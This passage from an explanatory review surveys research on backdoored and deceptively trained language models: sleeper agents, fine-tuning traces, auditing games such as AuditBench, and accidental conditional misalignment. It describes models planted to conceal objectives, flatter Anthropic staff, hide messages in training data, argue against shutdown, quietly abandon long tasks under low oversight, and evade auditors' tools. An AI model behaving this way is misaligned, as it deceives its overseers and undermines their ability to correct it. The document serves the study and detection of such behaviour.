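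Researchers have also argued about the sleeper agents, whose trojans survived safety training. Critics said that deliberately training a model to reason deceptively may produce different mechanisms from those that would arise by themselves, and that further training may affect the two differently. Defenders replied that the models kept reasoning deceptively throughout safety training, which did nothing to stop it. This is good evidence that safety training can leave deceptive reasoning in place, but it leaves open whether deception that arose by itself would be as persistent.

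Christiano and colleagues, whose proofs about trojans were partly motivated by deceptive alignment, say the analogy is imperfect because an attacker can design a trojan, while deceptive behaviour has to come out of the model's architecture and training data. They are therefore unhappy with defences that learn to predict the suspect model, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They have more hope for defences that look at how the model reaches its answer, because the mechanism behind the bad behaviour should be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs. A developer checking its own model can also use the whole record of its training. ARC, the research centre behind this work, acknowledges in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that the strength of the analogy limits what the proofs can tell us about deceptive alignment.

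### Traces of narrow training

There is now direct evidence that planted behaviour can be unrealistically easy to find. Researchers usually plant it by fine-tuning a finished model on many examples of one thing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 such models, which believed false facts, gave bad advice, loved cats or guarded a secret word. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and computed, for each of the first five tokens,

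δ = average over passages of (activations of the fine-tuned model − activations of the original)

δ revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the passages had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, which suggests that fine-tuning had affected more than that behaviour. When the researchers added a multiple of δ to the activations of the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

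An AI investigator that saw these results and could send five prompts worked out the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An investigator that could only chat with the models succeeded for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by always favouring baking slightly. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text stopped the investigator from succeeding, though it sometimes weakened the planted belief too. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. This method might therefore miss a model that became deceptive during such training.

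Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that, with few exceptions, each habit appeared about equally often under every method. The results of four interpretability tools still varied widely between methods. The most realistic method, which mixed the habit into a model's original training on people's preferences, often made the habit harder to detect. Habits learned by imitating another model's answers were usually much harder still to detect.

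Realistic models aren't always harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour can damage a model in ways that hide the behaviour. They re-examined 19 models from the submarine study's collection with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's activations into words. The tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. In the researchers' own models, which had biases about patients, a racial bias was easier to detect in models with more medical knowledge, but a gender bias was harder to detect in models that were better at conversation. These are only correlations, and the researchers warn that people could tune models to look realistic on these measures without making them so.

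### Auditing for hidden objectives

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that rates answers during training, and then to conceal this. Three of the four teams that investigated found the objective.

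Teams found some of the evidence inside the model, using sparse autoencoders to see which features were active. The study also used two techniques that need no access to the activations. One is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and the other is to give it plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. A model trained to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it outside that role.

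People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator and a much larger set of models. They planted each of 14 behaviours in copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models in total. Some behaviours had triggers. One made the model give only positive feedback to anyone who worked at Anthropic, and another made it hide messages about AI welfare in its output when that output appeared to be intended as training data.

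The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each row of the table adds one tool to ordinary chat:

| Tool | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
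| Choosing the first words of the answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering models towards honesty hurt the investigation because they often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these. Other tools turned up good evidence that the investigator ignored or misread. Sheshadri and colleagues expect this to improve as investigators become more capable.

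The investigator's success depended as much on how the researchers had planted the behaviour as on which tool it used. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On that group, the investigator did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

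The model that flattered Anthropic's staff shows why a method that finds planted behaviour may not find behaviour a model learns by itself. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the flattery. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed the clue. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. But the model invented those users because its fine-tuning data contained many of them. A model that had learned by itself to behave differently when nobody was watching might have no such examples to repeat.

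*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five models from November 2026 that misbehave only when their instructions suggest there is little oversight, a trigger closer to the one people fear. One argues against shutting down AI systems, and another quietly stops partway through long tasks. Each has a control model trained on the same prompts with good answers, so detecting fine-tuning isn't enough to identify the misbehaving model. However, the five models learned to misbehave from examples of the behaviour.

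### Triggers that nobody chose

Some hidden behaviour appears without anybody planting it directly, such as natural trojans in image classifiers. A more worrying example comes from a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code and found that it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, and in one experiment it depended on the context.

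Dubiński, Betley and colleagues show in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that such context-dependence is easy to produce by accident. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them normal and 20% for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when they asked it how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% were when they asked how to do so in the maritime industry. A remark about being bored on a fishing trip got misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, while the same remark about a road trip got none.

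They then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When the instructions asked for answers as Python code, the figure was 25.0%. With the same instructions, it was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code.

The researchers took models trained on insecure code and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, a usual remedy for bad behaviour. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the code. As with the sleeper agents, the later training contained nothing that triggered the bad behaviour.

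Another remedy, inoculation prompting, trains the model on examples with an added instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn the behaviour as part of its general character. This stopped the misbehaviour on ordinary questions, but the added instruction became a trigger for it, as did harmless instructions with a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning.

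These are the closest thing so far to trojans that a model learned by itself, since nobody chose the triggers or asked for the wider misbehaviour. They are also easier to miss in testing than typical planted trojans. A planted trigger often works nearly every time, but a tester who asked the question about the maritime industry 20 times would have about a 42% chance of seeing nothing wrong. However, the researchers supplied the bad examples and the triggers resembled them, so this isn't evidence of a model deliberately waiting to misbehave. A developer who still has the training data could look for such triggers by writing test questions that resemble it.

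### Why failure counts for more than success

Finding planted trojans is probably an easy test for a detection tool. Casper and colleagues call their benchmark a "basic sanity check" because training on poisoned data ties the trigger very strongly to the response, and ordinary faults may be much harder to find. A tool that passes may have detected only that strong link, or the traces of narrow fine-tuning.

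Failing to find planted trojans tells us more about a tool than finding them does, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a tool that can detect learned deception finds planted trojans 95% of the time, and a tool that can't still finds them 80% of the time, because they are easy to find. Someone who starts out thinking that a new tool has a 50% chance of being able to detect learned deception should lower that to 20% if the tool fails on trojans, but raise it only to about 54% if it succeeds.

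Failing to find a planted trojan isn't conclusive either, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly it should count against a tool. In their tests, a tool could fail because people didn't recognise a texture in the pictures it produced, and the logit lens did worse on models that fine-tuning had damaged. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning might miss a trojan that involves no reasoning but still catch a model that plans its deception in words.

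Methods that detect planted trojans may not detect hidden behaviour that a model learns by itself. For example, the success of linear probes on Anthropic's sleeper agents may depend on how the researchers planted the trojans. The sleeper agents are still enough to prove that hidden behaviour can survive standard safety training, because that claim needs only one example. But removing a planted trojan doesn't show that a method can remove behaviour a model learned by itself.

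Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways, because nobody knows which kind will most resemble future systems. A tool that works on all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one training method, but it has still been shown to work only on planted behaviour.
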